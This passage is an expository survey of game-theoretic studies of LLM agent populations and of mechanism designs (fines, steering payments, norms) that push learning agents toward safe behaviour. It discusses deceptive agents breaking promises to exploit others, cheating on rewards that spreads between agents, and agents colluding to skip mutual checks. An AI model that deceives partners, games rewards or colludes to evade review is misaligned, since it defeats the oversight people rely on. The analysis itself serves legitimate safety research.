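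Most of the all-aggressive endings that Zúñiga Bolívar calls equilibria are not Nash equilibria. In nine of the 12 combinations, the noiseless payoff tables show cooperative agents earning more than aggressive ones against every type of partner. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the direct prompt, for example, aggressive agents average 1.00 per round against one another, while a lone cooperative newcomer among them would average 1.89. The populations become all-aggressive by chance, which has a large effect among only 12 agents, and the simulation stops before a newcomer can arrive.

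In the other three combinations, aggressive agents do better than cooperative ones against aggressive partners, so the two attitudes form a coordination game like the fine game. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with the disguised prompt, excluding neutral agents, cooperative agents do better than aggressive ones only if they make up more than 28% of the population.

Asking a model to improve its own strategy also raised the payoffs of aggressive agents relative to cooperative ones, compared with the direct prompt, in all four models. For Claude, the share of all-aggressive endings rose from 2% to 23% in the balanced, noiseless case. A developer who uses self-criticism to make agents more effective could therefore also make aggression more viable.

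Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most aggressive model overall and GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative. The study can't show whether this difference comes from how the companies train their models, because each company's model also wrote the code for its own strategies. The two Gemini models also differed considerably from each other. Zúñiga Bolívar generated only one set of strategies per combination, so repeating the simulation 500 times doesn't show how much the results would change with a new set.

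### Larger groups

In a two-player game, a cooperative agent can stop cooperating with the partner that exploited it. Targeting an exploiter this way is harder in a large group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users whose AI assistants play in groups of 4 or 64. An assistant sees how many others cooperated in the previous round but not which ones, so it can't single out a free-rider.

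Each user chooses Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, and tells it to act either for the group or selfishly. After every generation of games, each user compares payoffs with another user chosen at random and may copy that user's model and instruction. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 100% at the highest.

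| | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a renewable resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Part of the difference comes from incentives. In the shared-fund game, each contribution of 1 grows to 2, which the group splits equally. A contributor gets back 0.50 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. In any single round, a player earns more by keeping the money at either group size, but the net loss from contributing nearly doubles, from 0.50 in the smaller group to 0.97 in the larger one.

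Cooperators are also more likely to meet only one another when groups are small. If half the users are group-minded, a group-minded user has a one in eight chance of having only group-minded partners in a group of four, but a chance of about 10⁻¹⁹ in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues suggest that all-cooperator groups earn high payoffs, which leads other users to copy their members.

In the disaster game, however, group-minded strategies tended to cooperate too much. Only half the group needs to contribute to prevent the disaster, and further contributions are wasted. A selfish agent that joins a group with more contributors than it needs can therefore earn more without causing the disaster, which makes group-minded populations easier to invade.

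### Agents that talk

Messages can help agents cooperate, but they also let deceptive agents exploit others. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave each copy of Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weights model, one of three instructions. Neutral agents were told only to maximise their payoff, benevolent agents were told not to deceive or exploit anyone, and deceptive agents were told to mislead others for their own benefit.

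Pairs of agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma for 30 rounds, and each move had a 10% chance of flipping. The table shows the row agent's average payoff per round when the agents could exchange one short message each round.

| | Neutral partner | Deceptive partner | Benevolent partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

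Benevolent agents earn the most against every type of partner, so under the replicator equation they take over from any starting mix that includes them. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners could respond by defecting. Honest messages helped other pairs recover from accidental defections. The result was less certain without messages. When the researchers resampled their games, an all-deceptive population was stable in 26% of the samples.

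The table also gives reasons for caution. Neutral agents earn 2.33 against one another and benevolent agents only 1.90, so a benevolent takeover makes everyone worse off. Benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only about a third of rounds, so "benevolent" describes their instructions better than their behaviour. Their advantage against neutral partners is 0.01 per round, which could easily be sampling error with 15 games per pairing. Even if the advantage is real, benevolent agents would need about 300 units of time to grow from 1% to half of a neutral population.

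Messages had a worse effect in a game with four agents and a shared supply of apples. Agents split the apples if they harvest and get nothing if they clean, but cleaning stops waste from ruining the supply. At least two agents have to clean in a typical round to keep up with the waste. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each benevolent agent's payoff fell from 2.14 to 1.38.

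In 43% of the rounds in which they harvested, deceptive agents had promised to clean. If the other agents punished this by refusing to clean, they would damage their own supply. Total payoffs in the mixed groups never exceeded 11.5, so an equal share would have been at most 2.9, far less than the deceiver earned. The researchers did not run the replicator equation on this game. But in both this study and the one by Willis and colleagues, cooperation did poorly when agents could not withhold its benefits from a particular free-rider.

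### Agents that read each other's code

Agents could also inspect one another directly. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the model Kimi-K2 write programs that received the opponent's code as input and then played on the agent's behalf. They instructed some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. Each agent could rewrite its program after seeing the opponent's previous one.

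The researchers measured payoffs between the three types and applied the replicator equation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both the honest type and the deceptive type could form a stable population. In the Coin Game, however, plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. Players in this game move around a grid and collect coins. A player earns 1 by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 if the opponent takes one.

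Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that tit-for-tat is easy to write for the Prisoner's Dilemma, while reciprocity in the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time. Access to the opponent's code may also have mattered less than the set-up implies, since programs examined it most in the first of ten rounds of rewriting and much less afterwards, as agents relied more on what had happened in earlier play.

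*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of access as something a designer can control. It gives programs partial information about their opponents and varies how much. In its Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more information raised both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that the replicator dynamics selected.

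Cooperation between agents is harmful when it means collusion. For example, two agents that review each other's work may both gain by agreeing to skip their checks, and being able to read each other's code could help them keep that agreement.

A simple calculation shows how recognition can start such cooperation. Suppose an agent cooperates only with partners it takes to be copies of itself. It always recognises real copies, but mistakes a defector for a copy with probability h. The payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one agent defects. If a share x of the population uses this strategy and the rest always defect, the strategy earns more than defection when

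x > h/(2 − 3h).

With perfect recognition, h is 0 and even a single pair of copies has an advantage. Defection then fails the tie-break condition for an ESS, because copies and defectors do equally well against defectors, but copies do better against copies. Copies must make up about 6% of the population to outperform defectors at an error rate of 10%, and 20% of the population at an error rate of 25%. If h is one half or more, defectors always do at least as well as copies.

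A designer can therefore make collusion harder to start by limiting what agents learn about one another. But the same limit can prevent cooperation that people want. In the farming simulation, agents could enforce sharing with humans only because they could read one another's principles.

### How much depends on the selection rule

In all of these studies, the researchers chose the rule by which types spread. A payoff table shows which types earn more, but not whether users will notice, care or switch. The rule can also change which type wins. If a company tested each of the three types of Gemma agent only against copies of itself and deployed the one with the highest score, it would choose neutral agents, which earn 2.33, whereas the replicator equation leads to benevolent agents.

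Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used a rule that favors successful strategies more strongly than the replicator equation does. Their main tournaments began with 24 agents, two for each of two language models and ten hand-written strategies such as tit-for-tat. After each phase, they multiplied each strategy's number of agents by the square of its payoff relative to the average and rounded the result. A strategy that earned 20% more than average grew by 44% before rounding.

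When each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2% of the time and grew from two agents to 16. GPT-4o-mini cooperated 96% of the time and had disappeared by the third phase. Mutual cooperation in every round could not be an equilibrium here, because with these payoffs it requires at least a 50% chance of another round, and the chance was 25%.

When the chance of ending was 25%, the number of agents using each strategy did not change in the tournament with the more advanced models. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe this population as remarkably stable, but rounding can explain the lack of change. A strategy with two agents has to earn about 12% more than average to gain a third agent, and about 13% less than average to lose one, so the population can stay the same even when one strategy earns a quarter more than another. The researchers also ran each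 main condition only once.

The rule in Willis and colleagues' simulation is much weaker. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, a user copies another with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β × payoff difference)),

where β is the strength of selection. At their main setting of β = 1, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and copies even the best possible performer at most 73% of the time. Raising β to 4 lifts that maximum to 98%. Stronger selection generally reduced the share of group-minded users, but sometimes raised welfare by favouring models whose selfish strategies were less destructive. Large groups remained riskier at every strength they tested.

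Willis and colleagues accordingly call their analysis "structural rather than predictive". It leaves out switching costs, brand loyalty and anything else users value besides payoffs. The agent types in these studies also come from prompts, so a simulation can show that selfish assistants would spread if people asked for them, but not how many people would ask.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

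Behaviour can also spread without a selection rule if agents change what they do after seeing what others do. Such influence is easy to confuse with a common cause. In the team experiment on reward hacking, a single sentence in the instructions accounted for an early rise in cheating that seemed to have spread between agents.

Where cheating does spread from agent to agent, one has to ask whether honesty was an equilibrium to begin with. Suppose an accepted result is worth 1 to an agent, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability s. The system accepts a cheat with probability a, and a rejected cheat costs the agent F. Honesty is then a best response only if

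s ≥ a − (1 − a)F.

If the system always accepts cheated results, an honest agent can at best match a cheating one, and only if it never fails. This is true whatever other agents do. So where cheating usually goes undetected and agents care only about having their results accepted, honesty is unlikely to be an equilibrium. Seeing a teammate cheat then only draws an agent's attention to an option that was already better for it.

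Payoffs may not be the whole explanation, though. Agents may learn from an example that a shortcut exists, or take cheating to be normal in their team. Showing them a teammate's cheat being rejected would test this, since it should make cheating look less profitable. If agents copy cheating whether or not it works, a larger fine may do little to stop it from spreading.

A simple model shows how far imitation alone could carry cheating through a network. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent decides afresh in every round. It cheats with probability 44% if at least one of its d neighbours cheated in the previous round, and with probability 2% otherwise. If each agent's neighbours are a new random draw every round, the share of cheats y settles where

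y = 0.02 + 0.42[1 − (1 − y)^d].

| Neighbours per agent | Long-run share of agents that cheat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 38% |

For each number of neighbours, the equation has only one solution between 0 and 1, and the population approaches it from any starting point. An all-honest population therefore has no basin of attraction in this model. Starting with honest agents only delays the spread of cheating, but cutting the number of neighbours from three to two reduces its long-run level by about two thirds.

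A committed minority (agents that never change their behaviour) would also have a gradual effect here. With three neighbours per agent, making a quarter of the agents permanently honest reduces cheating among the others from 29% to about 14%, and making half permanently honest reduces it to about 5%.

In the fine game, a committed minority can instead tip the whole population. If the fine is 0.3 and everyone else starts Safe, permanently Unsafe agents have no lasting effect on the others until they exceed 30% of the population. A designer who sees bad behaviour spreading therefore needs to find out whether safe behaviour is an equilibrium. In the fine game it is, so restoring enough safe agents is sufficient for recovery, but in the model of cheating the agents would drift back to cheating unless their connections or incentives changed.

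### Reasoning towards an equilibrium

Kang's theorem requires no selection or copying. Its agents pick one hypothesis about their partner at a time, at random, and respond as if it were true, which can be a mistake while they are unsure. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the expected loss is at most the probability that two independent picks would differ. If an agent gives one hypothesis a probability of 90% and another 10%, its expected loss is at most 0.18, and this limit falls to 0.02 when the probabilities are 99% and 1%.

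Kang's argument for these agents rests on several assumptions:

- **The list of hypotheses is finite and includes the partner's actual strategy.** This is plausible for two copies of one model running the same procedure, but much less so for agents from different developers.
- **Experience eventually rules out the wrong hypotheses that matter.** An agent can remain unsure between two strategies only if it would respond to both in the same way.
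- **Agents carry out the plans they choose.** An agent that picks a new plan every round may never follow any of them through.
- **The game is not too adversarial.** The condition excludes Matching Pennies, where a player that commits to one action always loses to a partner that responds well. It allows the inspection game, because an agent that always checks gets −1, which is also the lowest payoff the inspector can hold it to.

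Kang tested the idea with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weights model, playing against itself in five games for at least 200 rounds. In one version, the model chose its action directly. In another, it first predicted its partner's next move. In the full procedure, the model guessed its partner's entire strategy from a list, then used simulated play to find a good response. The table gives the share of play between rounds 190 and 200 that matched an equilibrium, with the range across the five games.

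| | Any equilibrium | A specified cooperative equilibrium | The same, when agents had to learn their payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing directly | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predicting the next move | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Guessing the whole strategy | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The middle column is the harder test. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma counts as a success in the first column, so a perfect score there is little evidence of cooperation. To sustain cooperation, an agent has to look more than one move ahead and consider how its partner will react in later rounds.

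However, the prompts for the cooperative tests described the intended pattern and the possibility that partners would follow it. All three versions received this information, so the comparison supports the value of planning ahead but does not show that agents would find the cooperative equilibrium on their own. The full procedure needed no extra training, but it did rely on a separate program to evaluate responses.

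Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem gives no limit on how long agents will take to approach an equilibrium. It also covers only what agents actually do, so their beliefs about situations that never arise can still be wrong. If safe behaviour depends on a shutdown threat that nobody has tested, years of equilibrium-like play wouldn't reveal whether the operator would carry it out.

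## Designing rules so that learning agents reach the safe outcome

In the fine game, a designer who knows the payoffs can choose a kind of stability and calculate the fine required for it. The effective fine in the table is how much more an agent expects to pay in fines if it skips a check than if it completes one. The last two columns assume that inspectors catch 10% of skipped checks and wrongly fine 1% of completed ones.

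| Target for all-Safe | Effective fine | Fine with these inspectors | Loss per round to a safe agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | None | None | 0 |
| Strict, evolutionarily stable, trembling-hand perfect, attracts nearby play | Above 0 | Above 0 | Close to 0 |
| Stochastically stable, with best responses and equal mutation rates | Above 0.5 | Above 5.6 | 0.06 |
| The only equilibrium, reached from every mixed start | Above 1 | Above 11.1 | 0.11 |

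When every agent plays Safe and inspection is perfect, nobody pays a fine, so the rule requires only the threat of a large enough one. If inspectors make mistakes, some agents will pay fines even though they behaved well.

A designer who controls the starting mix can set a smaller fine. If 80% of agents are Safe at launch, a fine of 0.25 puts the threshold at 75%, which leaves a margin of five percentage points. Without that control, the fine has to exceed 1, and a larger fine moves the population toward Safe faster. Under the replicator equation, a population that starts 1% Safe takes about 15 units of time to become half Safe at a fine of 1.2, and about 4 at a fine of 2.

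### Full implementation

A fine above 1 achieves full implementation, which means that every equilibrium gives the intended outcome. This is simple because the designer already knows that checking is right. In other cases, only the agents know the facts. Suppose two agents know whether a software release has a flaw, and the designer wants to release it only if it has none. The designer has to rely on the agents' reports, and both reports could be false.

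Economists call the facts the state, and the rules that turn reports into outcomes and payments a mechanism. Eric Maskin found that the designer's goal must meet a condition called Maskin monotonicity. The condition applies whenever the agents could report a false state that calls for a different outcome than the true one. At least one agent must then prefer some alternative to the outcome of the false report, even though it would not have preferred that alternative had the report been true.

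Without such an agent, nobody gains a new reason to deviate when the state changes. Reports that form an equilibrium when the release is sound also form one when it is flawed, so the mechanism releases the flawed software too. If both agents want the release whatever its condition, therefore, no mechanism can fully implement the designer's goal in Nash equilibrium. But suppose one agent is liable for damage, and gains 1 from a sound release but loses 2 from a flawed one. It would rather cancel only a flawed release, so the designer can safely let it challenge a report that the software is sound.

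Maskin monotonicity is also nearly sufficient, but many of the classic mechanisms remove unwanted equilibria by having agents who disagree each name a whole number and letting whoever names the highest choose the outcome. Everyone would like to have named a higher number, so disagreement is never an equilibrium. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, point out that nobody can simulate such a mechanism, because it has infinitely many messages, and that finite versions bring back unwanted mixed equilibria.

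Moore and Repullo's *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (1988) showed that, in many economic settings, mechanisms with at most three stages can implement almost any goal, even one that violates Maskin monotonicity. The paper counts only subgame perfect equilibria, so its result depends on sensible behaviour at stages that play may never reach, where learning agents get little practice.

### Goals that learning agents can reach

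Cabrales and Serrano (2011), in *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics*, asked what a designer can implement when agents switch to actions that would give them a better outcome at the moment. For play to settle permanently on the intended outcome, the goal must satisfy a slight variation of Maskin monotonicity and must never give an agent its worst outcome. The second condition is needed because an agent that already has its worst outcome can't lose by deviating. A designer can implement a goal in strict equilibria exactly when it meets these same two conditions.

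The outcome can still depend on the learning rule. Cabrales and Ponti (2000) studied a mechanism in which best-reply learning leads to the planner's outcome from any starting point where every strategy is in use. Under another evolutionary rule, the same mechanism can lead to an equilibrium with lower welfare.

William Sandholm's work on evolutionary implementation, including a 2002 paper on road pricing, sets a higher standard. Play should converge to the efficient outcome from every starting point under a wide range of learning rules. Sandholm's planner doesn't know what drivers want, but can observe traffic and charge each driver for the delay they cause others.

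In the fine game, the same principle sets the fine equal to the harm that a skipped check does to the partner. If the partner checked, it gets 0 instead of 2, so the fine is 2. If the partner skipped, it gets 1 instead of 2 before its own fine, so the fine is 1. When a share p of agents is Safe, the average fine is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, and the advantage of Safe is

(p − 1) + (1 + p) = 2p.

The payoff advantage of playing Safe is positive whenever anyone is Safe, so every mixed population moves to all-Safe. The designer has to know how much skipping checks hurts others, but not how much checking lowers the agent's own payoff.

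Congestion also helps the road planner, because a road becomes less attractive as more drivers choose it. Zusai describes a general class of "stable games", due to Hofbauer and Sandholm, in which any deviation from equilibrium becomes less attractive as more agents make it. In the fine game, by contrast, a move towards either action makes that action more attractive. A fixed fine can't change that, so it has to be large enough to make Safe the better choice whatever the other agents do.

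Another approach is to make the game contractive, so that the agents' best replies converge. In a contractive game, an agent's best reply always changes by less than the other agents' messages did. Suppose each of two agents wants to send 10 plus half of the other's last message. Starting from 0, they send 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching the only equilibrium, where both send 20. If each wanted to send 10 plus twice the other's last message, their distance from equilibrium would double every round.

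*Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2018) explains that contraction guarantees convergence to the unique equilibrium for a whole class of learning rules, including best replies to the last round, the last few rounds and the full record of play. An older criterion, supermodularity, applies when each agent wants to raise its action as others raise theirs. It guarantees only that play ends up between the lowest and highest equilibria. The fine game is supermodular, but with a fine below 1 its lowest and highest equilibria are all-Unsafe and all-Safe, so the guarantee does not rule out any outcome.

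In *Designing stable mechanisms for economic environments*, Healy and Mathevet (2012) proved that a mechanism cannot both implement standard ways of allocating private goods and paying for public ones and be contractive if each agent's message is a single number. They then showed how to do both by adding numbers to the messages. Sinha and Anastasopoulos adapted the idea to agents that communicate only with their neighbours in a network. For a single good, each agent reports its own demand and an estimate of every agent's demand, so 100 agents would send 101 numbers each.

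*A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* (Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei, 2026) adds random noise to agents' samples of their own benefits. The agents share limited resources, and each requests an amount and proposes a price. The payment formula creates a unique Nash equilibrium that maximises total benefit. At this equilibrium, the payments sum to zero and no agent does worse than it would by staying out. Each round, agents use the noisy samples to estimate their best reply and move part of the way towards it, and the expected squared distance from equilibrium goes to zero. In a simulation where 50 electric-vehicle drivers chose routes and charging stations in a model of Sioux Falls, the error fell to a ten-millionth of its starting value within 400 rounds.

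The proof covers only one algorithm, which the manager supplies, a limitation Sinha and Anastasopoulos criticise in earlier mechanisms. It also assumes that a round of best replies never moves two sets of strategies further apart, which Garjani and colleagues justify only for quadratic benefits. The number of samples agents draw must also grow exponentially over the rounds. A firm could impose such an algorithm on its own agents, but not on its competitors'.

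### A mechanism for correlated equilibrium

Simple learning rules lead to correlated equilibria, so a designer wants every such equilibrium to give the intended outcome. Banerjee and colleagues prove that Maskin monotonicity is necessary and sufficient for this when all the agents know the state and the designer can use payments.

In their example, a seller can make an object at a cost of 2 or 8, and a buyer values it at 12 or 20. The designer wants a price of 6 if the cost and the value are both low, and 10 otherwise. Suppose the cost is really 8 and the value is 12, but both agents report a cost of 2. The price would be 6, and the seller would lose 2. The designer therefore lets the seller choose to sell half a unit for 3 instead. A seller with a cost of 8 would lose only 1, so it accepts. A seller with a cost of 2 would get 2 instead of 4, so it has no reason to accept when the reported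 cost is true.

Each agent reports the state twice. Its first report includes its own type, meaning its cost or value. Its second report is a claim that determines the outcome unless someone challenges it. If an agent's stated type implies that it would prefer the alternative, the mechanism treats this as a challenge and usually provides the alternative. With a small probability, it instead runs a lottery that rewards agents for stating their own type truthfully.

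Three fines then remove false claims:

- An agent pays a heavy fine if its partner challenges its claim.
- It pays half as much if its partner's report about its type implies that it should challenge its own claim.
- It pays a tiny fine for certain errors in reporting its partner's type.

By Maskin monotonicity, whenever a false claim would change the outcome, some agent has a reason to challenge it. If the partner has that reason, the claimant is certain to pay the heavy fine, which exceeds any gain from lying. If only the claimant has it, the tiny fine makes the partner report the claimant's type correctly, which triggers the second fine. So at equilibrium no agent makes a false claim that changes the outcome, and no agent pays a fine. The argument still works when reports are correlated, because each step needs only one agent that could do better given its own message.

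Banerjee and colleagues simulated agents that start with random messages and learn by regret matching. They set the cost to 8 and the value to 12.

| Mechanism | Rounds to converge | Payments beyond the price |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for correlated equilibrium | About 200 | Stop at equilibrium |
| Designed for Nash equilibrium | 2,500 or more | Much larger along the way |
| The Nash mechanism with its lotteries always possible | About 5,000 | Never stop entirely |

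The theorem does not fully explain this speed. The learning rule printed in the paper compares past play with fixed messages, which guarantees only coarse correlated equilibria, which the theorem doesn't cover. The simulation also tests only one state, and the pricing goal violates Maskin monotonicity in another. If the cost is 2 and the value is 12, both agents can report a cost of 8 and trade at 10 instead of 6, which the seller prefers. No alternative with at most one unit for sale would tempt a seller with a cost of 2 away from this trade without also tempting one with a cost of 8, and the buyer's type is the same in both cases.

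Another obstacle is that regret matching has to track every possible message, and the number of messages grows quickly with the number of agents. With two agents that have two types each, each agent has 16 possible messages, but with ten such agents, each has about a million.

### Steering

A designer can also pay agents to move to a chosen equilibrium, with payments that shrink as the agents approach it. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) call this steering in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*. Suppose the fine is fixed at 0.3, and the designer offers 1 to any agent that checks while its partner skips. Checking then earns 0.3 more than skipping, whatever the partner does, and the designer pays less as agents skip less often.

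In a large population that follows the replicator equation, the safe share p grows at a rate of 0.3p(1 − p), while the designer pays p(1 − p) per agent. The total payment per agent is therefore the increase in p divided by 0.3. If agents meet once per unit of time, moving the population from 1% Safe to all-Safe costs about 3.3 per agent. Each agent then earns 2 per meeting instead of about 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues prove that for no-regret learners in general, no fixed total budget is always enough. In the fine game, two agents could both skip in every round where the offered payments leave mutual skipping an equilibrium. In any other round, one agent checks, the other skips, and the designer has to pay more than 0.7. A budget of 100 covers at most 142 such rounds. The agents then go back to skipping, and their average regret still goes to zero.

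The budget must therefore grow with the number of rounds T, but it can grow more slowly than T. When the target is a fixed action for each agent, the payment has two parts: compensation when others deviate, as above, and a small bonus α for playing the target action. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the average payment is at most

α + ε/α,

where ε is proportional to the agents' average regret. A large bonus is expensive in itself, while a small one lets agents deviate for longer, and setting α to √ε balances the two. Average regret typically falls in proportion to 1/√T, so the average payment falls as T^(−1/4) and the total grows as T^(3/4). Running the system 10,000 times as long cuts the average payment to a tenth but multiplies the total by 1,000.

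A strict target costs less because it needs no bonus. With a fine of 0.3 and exponential weights, the regret bound limits payments to about 1,100 per agent over 10,000 rounds and 11,000 over a million. The total grows no faster than √T, where T is the number of rounds.

Zhang and colleagues give a game whose best equilibrium is mixed and prove that vanishing payments alone can't steer agents to it. The designer must also send private recommendations and reward agents for following them. For example, a designer could draw an inspection schedule at random and privately tell the inspector when to inspect.

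Sequential games are harder to steer if the designer sees only the moves that agents actually make. Agents may reach the situation that calls for a payment so rarely that any fixed cap on payments is too low. Steering works if the cap can rise over time, but the guaranteed upper bound on the average payment over T rounds falls only as T^(−1/8). Zhang and colleagues found steering easier in practice than the theory suggests. In most of the games they tested, a cap of 8 or less was enough to bring a standard learning algorithm to the exact target.

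### Payoffs that the designer doesn't know or control

The price table and these payments require the designer to know the agents' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a designer can learn them. In each round, the designer lowers the payment for the agent's current action and raises the payments for its other actions. On average, the payments cancel out the agent's own preferences. For example, if checking is worth 0.3 more than skipping to an agent whose partner checks, the average payment for skipping ends up 0.3 higher than the payment for checking, and the designer can read off the difference.

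With several agents, the designer studies one at a time and uses signals and large payments to hold the others at chosen actions. The time required grows with the number of possible action combinations, which is about a million for 20 agents with two actions each. The procedure deliberately takes agents through unsafe combinations, so it belongs in a test environment. Once the designer has estimated the payoffs, it can steer the agents with an extra payment of at least twice the estimation error. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also allow permanent payments where the benefit to the designer justifies them.

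Less favourable conditions raise the cost. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) studies large populations in which each agent responds to the overall distribution of behaviour. Its bound on total cost grows as T^(5/6), so the average payment still approaches zero as T grows, but more slowly.

Lack of control is a more serious problem. If half the pressure on behaviour comes from a training reward that leaves out the fine, a fine of 1.2 has the same effect as a fine of 0.6, and all-Unsafe is a strict equilibrium again. The designer would have to double the fine or include it in the training reward.

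The law or an agent's limited funds may also rule out severe punishments. In *Safe Implementation*, Gavan and Penta therefore require outcomes to remain acceptable when agents deviate, whether by mistake or because the designer has misjudged their preferences. They find that this is often possible in important economic applications but can be very demanding when agents' preferences may vary widely. The mechanism for correlated equilibrium relies on fines larger than any possible gain from the outcome, so a single misread message could cost an agent a lot of money.

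### Enforcement that wastes output

Strong enforcement can prevent useful work, as norm enforcement did in the farming simulation. It can also force agents to do work that costs more than it is worth. Suppose a check on some task costs 5 instead of 2, with the same benefits as before. If the partner also checks, an agent's own check is worth 2 to each of them, or 4 in total, which is 1 less than it costs. A fine of 10 for not checking would force the agent to check anyway.

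A fine equal to the harm done to the partner avoids this. The fine is never more than 2, so the agent would pay it and skip the check. But setting the fine correctly requires the designer to estimate the harm accurately, including harm to people outside the game. Those estimates are least reliable for rare disasters, where a designer may reasonably accept some wasted checks.

### When a stable norm is wrong

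A norm that resists every disturbance also resists correction. Suppose the norm enforcers in the farming game have a faulty constitution, and the designer writes a better one that calls for just as much sharing. If norm enforcers mistake the new version for a weaker one, they will refuse to trade with farms that adopt it. Those farms can trade only with one another, and they grow faster than the rest only if they make up more than half the population. Releasing the correction to a few farms first, normally the careful approach, would therefore fail.

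Mistakes are easier to correct when stability comes from a rule that the designer can still change. If the checks in the fine game turn out to do harm that the payoffs leave out, the designer can repeal the fine, but a population that is 99% Safe would then take about 100 units of time to become half Safe. Also charging agents 0.2 for each check would cut this to about 15 units.

Temporary payments help for the same reason. With a fine of 0.3, all-Safe is a strict equilibrium, so agents that learn by small steps stay there after the designer withdraws the payments. The designer doesn't need to keep a stronger rule in place, and can move the agents again with new payments if the target proves wrong. Agents that are guaranteed only to have no regret might drift back, so the designer has to keep offering them the payments, although this costs little while they remain safe.

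Neither option is available to a designer who, like the humans in Chassang's model, chooses only the agents' starting principles. That designer could write an amendment rule into the norm, for example by having agents accept any constitution that carries the designer's cryptographic signature. Norm enforcers would then trade with corrected farms, so the correction could start with a few of them. But anyone who stole the signing key could rewrite the norm for the whole population. Requiring signatures from several independent people would reduce this risk but slow corrections.
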